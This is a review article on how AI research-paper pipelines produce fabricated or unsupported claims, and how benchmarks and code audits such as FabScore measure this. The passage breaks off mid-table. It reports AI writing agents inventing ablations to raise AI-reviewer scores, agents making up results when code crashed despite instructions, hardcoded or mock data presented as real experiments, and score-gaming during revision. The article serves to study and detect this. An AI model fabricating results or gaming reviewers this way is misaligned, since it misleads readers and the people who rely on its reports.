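# Fabricated and unsupported science in AI-written research papers: how it is measured and how it can be prevented before writing

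## How research materials become an AI-written paper, and where support is lost

AI-written research papers are scientific manuscripts whose text comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually come from a manuscript pipeline, a chain of AI steps that ends in a finished paper, rather than from a single prompt. The writing step uses research inputs: a summary of the idea, a log of the experiments, result files, code, figures and references. Most pipelines produce papers about machine learning, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory.

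A paper consists largely of claims, which are single checkable statements such as a number, a description of a method or a remark about earlier work. A claim has support when the recorded work or the cited source confirms it. Support can be lost whenever output is passed from one step to the next, and the finished text often doesn't show the loss.

### From idea to revised draft

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) described the first pipeline to cover the whole process in machine learning, and later systems have kept most of its steps. People supply a small working program, and a language model proposes changes to it that might be worth testing. For each idea, the model writes a short record with a description, an experiment plan and its own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas that are too similar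 to published work.

The experiment step turns the plan into code and runs it. When a run fails, a coding assistant receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each completed run, the assistant receives the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next run, for up to five rounds. It also records what each figure contains. The writing step receives these notes and figures as the record of the experiments, so it lacks any details they omit. One sample paper listed V100 graphics processors as its hardware, but the experiments had run on H100s. The model's input did not include this information, so the model filled in a plausible answer.

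The 2024 system fills in a blank conference template section by section, with the earlier sections as context. It then searches the literature for the related-work section in up to 20 rounds. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent (a language model that can use tools and act over several steps) that turns the inputs into an outline, with a plan for the figures, a literature search strategy and a list of points for each section. A second agent finds candidate references on the web, confirms in Semantic Scholar that each exists, fetches the abstracts and drafts the introduction and related work. Another agent extracts numbers from the log, builds the tables and writes the remaining sections.

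Copying results into a paper can introduce errors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that starts from one published paper and tries to improve on its method. The writing agent receives the original paper's source files, the code of the new method and structured summaries of the results. Some of those results come from ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Transcription errors fell markedly once the system converted the ablation summaries into finished tables automatically.

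In the last stage, an AI reviewer, which is a language model instructed to score the paper as a peer reviewer would, lists weaknesses, and the writing agent revises the draft in response. PaperOrchestra keeps a revision if the overall score rises, or if it stays the same with no net loss on the finer scores. Otherwise it restores the previous version and stops. No new experiments run at this stage, so the agent can respond to a request for more evidence only by changing the text. Miyai and colleagues found during development that when the AI reviewer criticized thin ablation studies, the writing agent often invented ablations, and the review score went up. Writing instructions can also lead to fabrication without any reviewer. An early prompt for the AI Scientist called for ablations and confidence intervals in every paper, and the system sometimes made up a whole table of ablations it had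 never run.

### Systems that experiment and systems that only write

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces automated research to the "Robot Scientist" programme in yeast genetics two decades ago, which logged its hypotheses and their provenance (the recorded path from a claim back to the file, run or source it came from) in machine-readable form. Few later systems do this. Of 24 runnable systems in the survey, 83% release code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

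The AI Scientist appeared in August 2024 and produced papers for less than $15 each. The following April, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version that no longer needed a human-written program as its starting point. This version explores many variants of an experiment in parallel and carries the best one through four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main research agenda and ablations. It drafts the paper in a single pass and then revises it. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop. Other groups released AI-Researcher and DeepScientist in the same period, and Jr. AI Scientist followed in November 2025.

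The scale changed in 2026, when *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported 166 complete papers on 67 topics from one public deployment. The system has separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, which exchange files through a shared workspace. The planning agent converts each proposal into an ordered list of experiments that a program can check for format and completeness. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put the pace of an early run at one paper every 2.3 hours.

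The systems from the AI Scientist to FARS run their own experiments. PaperOrchestra is a standalone writer. A person gives it an idea summary, an experimental log, a conference's template and guidelines and, optionally, figures. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system between these two kinds, in which a person supplies the hypothesis and the software does the mathematics, the experiments and the writing. Each stage must produce named files. The software can check that a file exists and is readable, but its developers acknowledge that it cannot certify that the contents are correct.

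A system that runs its own experiments could in principle fill a gap in the evidence by going back and running the missing test, and an auditor can compare the files in its working directory with the paper. A standalone writer has only the materials it received. If the log contains no ablation, the writer can leave the subject out, mark the gap or invent a result. Some 2026 designs try to determine in advance which of these the writer does. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) proposes writing only from a registry of validated claims, and *Paper Pilot* (2026) keeps a log of missing information and unresolved placeholders.

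### Why a coherent paper may still lack support

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) explain that internal consistency, which readers tend to trust, is a poor guide to whether a pipeline's paper is correct, because each stage uses the output of the one before. Suppose a literature summary gives the wrong score for an earlier method. The idea step then proposes to beat that score, the experiment step uses it as the baseline, and the abstract, results and conclusion all report a gain over it. They write that such a paper "appears internally coherent, precisely because the same error is reflected consistently across sections".

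Agreement between sections is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is correct, because the pipeline writes them all from the same notes, and often from one another. An invented result in the notes can therefore appear consistently throughout the paper. Contradictions come mainly from late errors that affect one part of the text and miss another, so they can occur even when the result is real. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a generated paper whose abstract and body gave a growth rate for *E. coli* bacteria of 0.4678 per hour, while the matching table cell was blank. The experiment had measured that rate, but a later clean-up step had removed it from the table.

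How quickly errors build up along the chain is uncertain. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage pipeline for reviews of medical evidence, calculates that if each stage is right 95% of the time and the stages fail independently, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The paper says this substantially overstates the problem, because people correct errors at set points, many errors do not spread, and the statistical stages use ordinary software. A fully automated pipeline lacks the human corrections, but the other two reasons may still apply.

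Polished writing is no better than consistency as a sign that a paper's claims are supported. In *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for economics papers, rounds of simulated review and revision raised the mean clarity score from 4.3 to 6.4 out of 10, but raised novelty only from 5.2 to 5.5. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) scores presentation separately from hallucination (content without a basis in the source material). In one incident reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 model, while helping with the paper, produced accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported statements about the paper's structure, with no obvious difference in tone or confidence.

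### The ways a claim can lack support

In an invented example, a researcher compares a standard text classifier with a new one that adds a word filter and a longer training schedule. The log records one dataset, one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run) and two accuracies: 81.2% for the standard classifier and 83.9% for the new one. It contains no ablation. A writing step might produce any of the following sentences from this log.

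| Sentence in the draft (invented) | Content of the log (invented) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "On this dataset, with one random seed, the new classifier reached 83.9% accuracy and the standard one 81.2%." | Both values, for those two classifiers | Supported |
| "The standard classifier reached 83.9% accuracy." | 83.9%, for the new classifier | Misattributed |
| "Without the word filter, the new classifier's accuracy falls to 82.3%." | No such run and no such value | Fabricated |

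The fabricated sentence is arguably the most persuasive of the three, because its number falls between the two real ones and it answers a question any reviewer would ask.

Fabrication means reporting data, procedures or results that the work did not produce, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In papers written by Jr. AI Scientist, Miyai and colleagues found descriptions of auxiliary experiments that were never run, even though the instructions forbade such descriptions. These tended to appear in ablations and analysis, where readers are less likely to look than in the main results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in such systems, also counts it as fabrication when a report names the specified model or tool but the run used a different one.

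In misattribution, the number is real but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where a paper prints a standard deviation in place of a mean. Searching the files for the value will not expose the error, because the value is there. Checking that the paper's numbers are consistent with one another will not expose it either, because that cannot show which run produced them. A number that appears in no file may be invented, or the system may have computed it without saving it, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues label such values "not found" rather than fabricated.

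Some sentences can be classed as either a number from the wrong source or a fabrication. Suppose the draft had read, "Without the word filter, the new classifier reaches 81.2%." The log does contain that value, but for the standard classifier, and the experiment described in the sentence never happened. Under the labels of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this is a number from the wrong source. Under a rule based on whether the procedure took place, it is a fabrication. Rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if each study's definitions are given too.

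A reference can be false, meaning that the cited work does not exist, or it can be real but not contain what the text attributes to it. Looking up every entry in a database leaves little opportunity for false references, but Miyai and colleagues caught their agent adding nonexistent papers to the bibliography file during revision. Their finished papers had no false references, though they frequently had irrelevant ones, which the researchers attributed to the agent having read only the abstracts of the newly added works.

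A method description can also differ from the code that was run. One of the Jr. AI Scientist papers describes a processing step that the program includes as an option but the experiments never used. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how strict the standard is. Meng and colleagues accept simplification and object only when a paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm, so they might well accept a description that includes an unused option.

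Selective reporting is harder to detect because every number in the paper may be true and correctly labelled. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) distinguishes choosing the metric that makes the result look best from trying many models and reporting only those with the best test scores. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case of the second kind, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. If the invented log held only the best of twenty seeds, its 83.9% accuracy would be real but misleading.

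In honest error, unlike all of these, the report matches the record and the fault lies in the work or in reading it. Yamada and colleagues examined the code behind the second AI Scientist's workshop paper and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The reported scores came from real runs, but the runs were a weak test of what the model had learned. One of the paper's captions also gave a wrong interpretation of a curve. A borderline case is the first AI Scientist's description of a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The numbers had support, but lower is better on that measure, so they did not support the claim of improvement.

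Deliberate fraud requires a person who intends to deceive, and it can occur before the pipeline starts. If the researcher in the example had typed 83.9% into the log without running anything, the first sentence in the table would still match the log exactly. A standalone writer given only the log could not detect the fabrication.

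## Experiments on the writing step alone

Measuring what a writing step adds to its inputs requires knowing what a correct paper would contain, which nobody knows in advance for new research. Reconstruction experiments therefore start from a published paper. The experimenter reduces it to raw materials, such as a summary, result tables and references, and an AI agent writes a new paper from them without running any experiments. The experimenter then checks the new paper against the original.

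### From a published paper to a test

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, published in April 2026 by the group that built Jr. AI Scientist, applies this design to PaperWrite-Bench, a collection of 51 recent conference papers, mostly on machine learning and computer vision. Of these, 32 propose a method, 12 introduce a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) and 7 do both.

GPT-5 wrote an overview of each paper's motivation, method and main results in an average of 463 words. The researchers checked that each overview held enough information to reconstruct the paper. The writing agent also received the original paper's tables and figures with shortened captions, its section headings, its bibliography with an abstract for each entry and, where available, its code. These inputs include most of the numerical results but much less about how the method works or how the original researchers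 set up their experiments, although an agent can find some of that in the code.

One of the evaluation's two main parts measures presentation. GPT-5.4 listed the points in each section of the original paper, usually 10 to 15, and the researchers corrected the lists. GPT-5.4 then scored how well the new draft covered each point, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully and accurately described). Tables and figures received scores on the same scale.

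The other part looks for factual errors. GPT-5.4 extracts the checkable claims from the draft and sorts them into three classes:

- **Supported:** the original states the claim, or the claim follows from it.
- **Neutral:** the original does not contain the claim but does not conflict with it either.
- **Contradictory:** the claim conflicts with specific information in the original.

A contradiction is major if it would mislead a reader, such as a wrong number, a fabricated result or a wrong description of the method. Loose wording and overstated generalizations are minor. A coding agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, then rechecks every contradiction. It can read the original's source files, code, tables and figures, and can move a claim to one of the other two classes. The published error counts include only the major contradictions that remain.

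The researchers tested both parts against human judgement. Three experienced conference reviewers compared 72 pairs of drafts, and their preferences agreed fairly well with the presentation scores (a rank correlation of 0.578, where 1 would be perfect agreement). To check the error counts, the researchers examined 97 claims the system had marked as major contradictions and found that 96% were genuine contradictions or fabrications. They did not look for errors the system had missed, because that would have taken too much work. The counts are therefore closer to a minimum than a full tally.

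### Differences between agents and models

The experiment compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each ran with an older and a newer model, and Claude Code also ran as a team of agents.

| Agent | Model | Presentation (1–5) | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
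| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, team of agents | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 |

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* describes these results as a trade-off in which Claude Code presents the material better but averages more than 10 major contradictions per paper, while Codex averages about 3. The trade-off fits only the newer models. With GPT-5, Codex had the lowest presentation score in the table and still made about as many errors as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Switching Codex to GPT-5.4 improved both measures. The low error count therefore seems to come more from GPT-5.4 than from Codex, and presentation can improve without adding errors.

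Two features of the scoring may have helped GPT-5.4. The count is per paper, not per claim, so a draft with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. GPT-5.4 also did the first sorting of claims, including those in its own drafts. If it missed more errors in its own drafts than in the others, the hand check of 97 marked claims would not have revealed this.

Most errors were in the technical sections. With Sonnet 4.6, the method and experiment sections accounted for 8.3 of the 10.4 major contradictions per paper, and the abstract for only 0.2. A reader who compared only the abstract with the original would usually find no major contradictions. Citations improved more than the rest of the text. Claude Code cited an average of 3.5 works missing from the supplied bibliography with Sonnet 4, and 0.2 with Sonnet 4.6. Codex cited none with either model.

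The researchers also published two annotated drafts of a paper on PINO, a method for animating groups of people with a model trained on pairs. The draft by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 has 13 major contradictions, and the draft by Codex with GPT-5.4 has 3. Most of the 13 concern how the method works, its settings or earlier work, where the inputs gave less detail, and none concerns a value copied from a results table. The Claude Code draft gives a learning rate (the size of the steps in an optimization) of 0.01 and a limit of 50 steps, whereas the original used 0.003 and 100 steps. The Codex draft has the correct number of steps but omits the learning rate from its description of the optimization.

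Some of the errors have other causes. Both drafts use the first person in the group as the fixed reference for everyone added later, although the original allows any earlier person to fill that role. Two different models made this mistake, so it likely came from the material they shared. The Claude Code draft also claims that each part of the method fixes one problem without making the others noticeably worse, but in the table Claude Code had received, adding the first part raised the rate of one kind of violation from 0.500 to 0.917. A fuller summary might not have prevented this error, because Claude Code had the evidence and misread it.

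### The effect of longer overviews

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* also tested directly whether less detailed inputs lead to more errors. For 12 of the papers, Claude Code wrote one draft from the usual short overview and another from a long one, which averaged 1,492 words and described the method and experimental design in more detail.

| Model | Major contradictions, short overview | Major contradictions, long overview | Presentation, short overview | Presentation, long overview |
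|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 3.49 | 3.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 3.83 | 4.17 |

The count fell by about a third with Sonnet 4 and by about three quarters with Sonnet 4.6. Presentation also improved, so the extra accuracy did not come from vaguer writing.

The two overviews of the paper EgoLife show what the longer one adds. EgoLife includes a system that answers questions about a week of video by first retrieving relevant clips. The short overview mentions retrieval but not the number of clips. The long one adds that the system retrieves three 30-second clips and that GPT-4o writes the final answer. A writer with only the short overview can look for these details in the code, leave them out or guess.

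This is the best-controlled evidence that incomplete inputs cause invention, because the model, tables, figures and code stayed the same while the overview changed. The test was small, with 12 papers and two models from one company. The long overviews also came from the answer key, so their extra details were mostly correct and relevant. A researcher's own notes could be just as long but contain mistakes, which a faithful writer would copy into the paper.

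On these 12 papers, the newer model was much more accurate than the older one when both had long overviews, but no more accurate when both had short ones. Better models may therefore reduce errors mainly by making fuller use of the information they receive. GPT-5.4 is a possible exception, since it averaged only 3.0 major contradictions across all 51 papers with short overviews. It may have read the code more carefully or left out more details, but the published counts are not enough to tell which.

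### PaperWritingBench and what it leaves uncounted

Song and colleagues built a larger reconstruction test, PaperWritingBench, to evaluate their PaperOrchestra system. It contains 200 papers accepted in 2025, half by the computer vision conference CVPR and half by the machine learning conference ICLR. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each paper into an idea summary and an experimental log, and removed the title, authors, citations and references to figures.

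The idea summary comes in a sparse version of about 590 words, which describes the method without mathematical notation, and a dense version of about 1,070 words, which keeps the definitions and equations. The writer gets the same experimental log with either version. The log averages about 1,530 words for CVPR papers and 2,390 for ICLR papers, and it records the datasets, settings, result tables, ablations and written observations based on the original figures. Even with the sparse summary, the writer therefore has a nearly complete record of the results.

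The benchmark compares the finished draft's reference list with the original's and reports separate results for essential and merely useful citations. Language models grade the introduction and related work on a scale of 0 to 100, and two AI reviewers assess the whole paper. Language models also compare drafts in pairs, as did 11 human researchers for a sample of 40 papers. A judge might mark a draft down for a suspicious number, but none of these main scores counts invented results or other claims that lack a basis in the log.

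This limits what can be learned from the comparison of sparse and dense summaries. On overall quality, drafts from dense summaries won 43% to 56% of the comparisons, depending on the conference and the judging model. Drafts from sparse summaries won 18% to 24%, and the rest were ties. The quality of the literature review hardly differed, which Song and colleagues attribute to PaperOrchestra's own literature search. The judging models thus preferred papers written from dense summaries, but the comparison does not show whether those papers also contained less invented content.

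One published pair of drafts suggests that they might. It concerns GOAL, a neural network for routing and scheduling problems. The network calculates a score for how strongly one point in a problem should influence another. Each point supplies a query *q* and a key *k*, which are lists of numbers, and the connection between two points can supply its own versions, *q′* and *k′*. The draft from the dense summary adds these together before multiplying:

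(*q* + *q′*) · (*k* + *k′*) = *q* · *k* + *q* · *k′* + *q′* · *k* + *q′* · *k′*

The draft from the sparse summary has only the terms *q* · *k* + *q* · *k′*, divided by a scaling factor, which is a different calculation. The longer formula is probably closer to the original, because the dense summary was designed to preserve the original's equations. The sparse summary described the mechanism only in words, and the writer apparently made up a plausible equation, despite instructions to avoid incorrect mathematics.

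Song and colleagues present the pair as differing in technical depth and call the sparse version a conceptual, high-level overview. A reader who tried to rebuild GOAL from that draft would build something different. The formula would probably count as a major contradiction under the rules of *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, but in PaperWritingBench it matters only if a judge objects to it.

A test can also use the supplied materials, rather than the original paper, as the answer key. In *ReasFlow* (2026), which describes a system for research in applied mathematics, a language model receives the generated paper and the research materials that the writing system had. It checks whether every checkable statement can be traced to those materials and whether the paper's pseudocode matches the source algorithm, including the order of the steps and the update rules. An invented ablation or learning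 rate would count as unfaithful, whatever the original paper contained. However, the test would not catch a mistake copied from the materials.

### When the missing experiment was never run

In a reconstruction test, a detail missing from the inputs still exists in the original paper, whereas in a real project the experiment may never have been run. Most of the evidence on real projects comes from Miyai and colleagues, who recorded the failures they saw while developing Jr. AI Scientist.

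Their writing agent revised each draft in three rounds, partly in response to comments from AI reviewers based on GPT-4o. The agent invented ablations in reply to the reviewers' criticism. The reviewers saw only the manuscript, so they could not tell these ablations from real ones, and the score rose.

The developers first instructed the agent not to invent data or results if a reviewer asked for a new experiment, a comparison with data it lacked, or an analysis that the available information could not support. The agent still tended to fabricate unless it also had enough correct information about the real experiments. The developers therefore gave it structured summaries of the results that described each setting and its outcome in detail, which they found particularly important. Even with both measures, some invented experiments still appeared in the finished papers.

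Miyai and colleagues do not report how often the agent fabricated results before and after each change, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their observation still agrees with the experiment on longer overviews. That experiment was controlled but used artificial gaps, whereas the developers of Jr. AI Scientist encountered real gaps but were trying to improve a system, not trying to isolate one cause.

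The project also shows that the draft with the highest review score may not be the most accurate. The system produced 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers, and the developers picked the best of each six by reading the papers and checking the results and code. For one starting paper, they chose a draft that a separate AI reviewer had scored at 6 over drafts scored at 6.25 and 6.5, which contained more false numbers and claims. This is a single case, and the reliability of AI reviewers needs larger tests.

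Song and colleagues require PaperOrchestra's revision agent to check all numbers against the experimental log and to ignore any request for experiments that the log does not contain. They explain that the agent cannot run code and might otherwise fabricate results or promise future work. Under these rules, revising the text alone still raised the acceptance rate predicted by an AI reviewer by 19 percentage points for CVPR papers and 22 for ICLR papers.

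The same instructions forbid the revision agent to state any limitation explicitly. In early tests, the agent had learned to raise its score by listing missing comparisons as limitations, and the developers wanted it to improve the paper instead. But if a reviewer asks for an ablation that does not exist, the agent is not allowed to invent it or to tell the reader that it is missing, so the paper can look more complete than the work behind it. By contrast, *Paper Pilot* puts a visible placeholder where a requested finding is absent from the data.

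### Limits of the reconstruction design

The papers in these tests had already passed peer review at leading conferences, so they usually had complete main experiments, publishable results and the expected ablations. Much of what a manuscript pipeline produces is less complete. An unfinished project may have one random seed, no ablations and a result that barely differs from the baseline. A writer that performs well with materials from a successful paper could behave differently when an honest account of the work would make a weak paper. Neither reconstruction benchmark includes failed or abandoned projects.

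The original paper is also an imperfect standard for checking a draft. A claim that does not appear in it may still be true, so *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* has a neutral class and instructs the checking model not to treat absence as contradiction. But an invented result can also be classed as neutral if nothing in the original conflicts with it. The Claude Code draft about PINO reports that animating two people takes about 90 seconds on a particular graphics processor, and five people roughly six minutes. None of the 13 annotations mentions these times. Either the original reports them too, or the checker accepted measurements that do not appear in the original. The checker could miss an invented ablation in the same way, although the scoring rules list fabricated results among the major errors. The counts therefore measure conflict with the original and probably understate fabrication.

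A correct statement can also be marked as an error when the paper and its code disagree. The Claude Code draft received a major contradiction for describing a penalty for people who stand too far apart, because the original paper describes only a minimum distance. The Codex draft attributes an optional maximum distance to the released code and received no annotation for this. If the code does contain that option, the Claude Code draft may have described the software correctly. The second check, which has access to the code, should catch some of these cases.

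Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, conclude that some reconstruction errors cannot be attributed to the writer alone, because the writer may not have been given the necessary information. Their example is CiteBench, an earlier test in which models write citation passages from supplied papers. Some target passages contain facts missing from the models' permitted inputs, so no system could reproduce them without guessing. This matters most for presentation scores, which fall when a detail is missing. The argument is weaker for contradictions, because a writer that was not given a learning rate can leave it out.

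Models may also remember the original papers from their training data. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* uses recent papers, but its overviews begin with the original title, which could help a model recall the text. PaperWritingBench removes titles and authors and instructs the writer to use only the supplied materials, but its published sample still contains the method's name (TSAM) and exact scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge the risk and note that any advantage from memory should be equal across the systems they compare, because all of them use the same underlying model.

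That defence does not cover comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 and may have been trained on more of the test papers, which could explain part of its lower error count. Memorisation would also make every error count lower than it would be for new research, which has no published paper to be memorised. It is less likely to explain the benefit of longer overviews, because the same model wrote from both versions.

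Newer models have since replaced all those tested here. In Codex, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 cut major contradictions by about 70%, so an average of 10 per paper, or even 3, is a poor estimate for current systems. The benefit of fuller inputs may persist in newer models, since it was greater with the newer of the two Sonnet models.

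## Audits that check papers against their code and logs

An AI system that runs its own experiments leaves behind code, result files and logs. An artifact audit checks the finished paper against these files, so it can test new research that has no published original to compare it with. The auditor is usually a coding agent. It extracts claims from the paper, looks for evidence about each one in the code and logs, reruns experiments where reading does not settle the question, and gives a verdict. People check some of its findings.

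Access to a paper's code and logs makes faults easier to find. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a language model checked for data leakage, in which test data reaches the training process. It classified 45.5% of cases correctly from the paper alone and 80.0% when it also had the code and logs. Its accuracy at detecting selective reporting of the best test results rose from 53.5% to 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues cite a related result from AstaBench, a collection of tests for research agents. In 16% of its assessments, a required research step appeared complete in the paper, but the code or other files contradicted it.

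### The ten tasks behind an 80% figure

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025) reported that coding agents frequently produce fabricated or invalid results, "e.g., in 80% of the cases". The benchmark contains 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine learning conferences, but the 80% figure comes from only ten, which the researchers chose by hand. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments, and in eight of the ten tasks the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. The later survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the finding as eight of ten tasks.

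Ten tasks are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Even if they had been a random sample, eight out of ten would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

An AI reviewer with access to the code and logs identified the eight cases. Human reviewers, who worked mostly from the papers, found fewer. They relied on spotting implausible values, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should have given about 0.5.

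Chen, Xiong and colleagues then used the execution logs to trace the source of the false data. When a program crashed or a software dependency was missing, the agent often made up plausible results and carried on, even when explicitly told not to. The data were fabricated before the writing step, so even a writer that reported them faithfully could not have prevented the problem.

The researchers also examined ten papers from their own system, MLR-Agent, and ten from the second version of the AI Scientist. Two language models marked possible fabrications, and people checked the evidence for each. More than half of each system's papers contained invented results, and more than half described methods that the code never implemented. Almost all of the AI Scientist papers had both faults.

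### How FabScore reaches a verdict

MLR-Bench's main figure classifies whole tasks, so a single invented number and a wholly invented experiment can count the same. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FabScore*, moved to individual claims. Their system uses a coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, in four stages:

1. **Extraction:** The agent lists every number in the tables and results sections, along with each figure. It skips captions, settings such as batch size, and statements without a number, such as "significant improvement".
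2. **Static analysis:** The agent reads the code and stored files without running anything. Some claims end here, because a log confirms them or the code plainly contradicts them. An image file alone cannot confirm a figure, so the agent also needs the data behind it.
3. **Execution:** The agent runs the relevant code for claims that remain open.
4. **Verdict:** Each claim receives one of six labels.

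The labels are:

- **Verified:** the code, stored records or a new run support the claim.
- **Data fabrication:** the paper describes different data from those the code uses.
- **Experiment fabrication:** the paper describes a different procedure from the one in the code.
- **Result fabrication:** the reported value differs from the value that the experiment produces or the logs contain.
- **No code files:** the agent finds no relevant code for the claim.
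- **Insufficient evidence:** some relevant material exists, but it does not settle the question.

FabScore treats claims with no code files or insufficient evidence as unverifiable, not as fabricated.

A claim with several faults is labeled by the one that comes first in an experiment: data, then procedure, then result. For example, one conference submission reported a 15–30% relative improvement on real datasets, but its code contained scores typed in by hand and a comment about creating synthetic data. The typed-in scores alone would count as experiment fabrication, but the claim is labeled data fabrication because the submission also described its data falsely.

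### Rates by source

Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers with available code and extracted 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of them, could not verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Experiment fabrication accounted for 16.8% of all claims, result fabrication for 3.0% and data fabrication for 1.4%.

The papers came from three AI systems (the first version of the AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. People also contributed to the Agents4Science papers.

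| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

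About a fifth of the claims were fabricated, but 69 of the 144 papers (48%) contained at least one fabrication. The overall share of fabricated claims depends heavily on the mix of papers. The accepted conference submissions made up 19% of the papers but supplied 35% of the claims.

FabScore rated 11.7% of the claims in accepted submissions as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected ones, but more than two thirds of the claims in accepted submissions were unverifiable. Among the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated in accepted submissions and 64% in rejected ones, a much smaller but still large difference. Missing code can therefore make a group of papers look more reliable than it is.

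Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because it uses newer models and a more elaborate division of work between agents. The AI Scientist started with fixed datasets and working code, and it fabricated no data. MLR-Agent had no starting code, and about half of its claims were fabricated. But these systems also used different language models and worked on different problems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one feature.

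### Hardcoded values, mock data and plain mistakes

A language model sorted the 1,479 fabricated claims by cause. The most common cause of the 99 data fabrications was the use of mock data in place of the real dataset (64.6%), which tended to happen when a system could not find the data it needed. The most common cause of the 1,174 experiment fabrications was replacing part of the experiment with a value that was simulated or written directly into the program (44.6%). Such values account for over a third of all fabrications in the study, while mock data account for about 4%. Most of the 206 result fabrications conflicted with the system's own stored logs.

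One Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points, for a method called BiCA. The paper defined success as reaching a task's goal within a limited number of steps. But the evaluation script produced the rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any successes. Rerunning the script would give a similar number and seem to confirm the result, so only reading the code reveals that the result was made up.

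Other cases look more like mistakes. A wrong formula or metric caused 24.0% of the experiment fabrications, and programming bugs caused 3.5%. In many of these cases, the system may have run the experiment and reported its output, but the code calculated the wrong quantity. Without these two categories, which make up about 320 claims, the overall fabrication rate would be about 17%.

### How many fabrications FabScore missed

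Six AI researchers checked the 144 fabrications that FabScore had found in 30 randomly chosen papers, with two researchers examining each one. They confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with FabScore on the type of fabrication in 119 of those. Most disagreements were over claims that FabScore had labelled as result fabrication but where the researchers found a deeper conflict between the experiment and the code.

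Nobody searched the 30 papers for fabrications that FabScore had missed, because doing so by hand would have taken too much work. But results from a second coding agent suggest that FabScore missed many when it used Claude Code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also ran it with Codex, using GPT-5.4, and Codex reported 337 fabrications in the same papers. People confirmed 270 of them, compared with 142 for Claude Code.

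The comparison is inexact because the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. Codex also wrongly flagged far more claims, usually by calling them fabricated when the evidence was merely insufficient. The researchers chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered precision critical. The published rates therefore probably miss many real fabrications, although the broad definition also counts some mistakes as fabrications. AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications found in the conference papers.

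The 28.8% of claims that FabScore could not verify need separate treatment, because a failed check often has an innocent explanation. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) audited 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers, after asking the papers' authors what their code could reproduce. Of 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required no action from the authors. For example, privacy rules can keep a dataset closed, and a full experiment may take too long to repeat. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair.

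The conference could ask authors to explain their files or supply missing ones. An auditor of a fully automated pipeline may have no one to ask, and so may never be able to settle a claim if the records are incomplete.

### The Chain-of-Evidence standard

FabScore mainly covers numerical results. Meng and colleagues' ScientistOne paper proposes a wider standard, Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable through recorded steps to a source. The paper defines four types of claim and the evidence each requires, but its audit tests only part of this standard.

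| Type of claim | Required evidence | What the audit checks |
|---|---|---|
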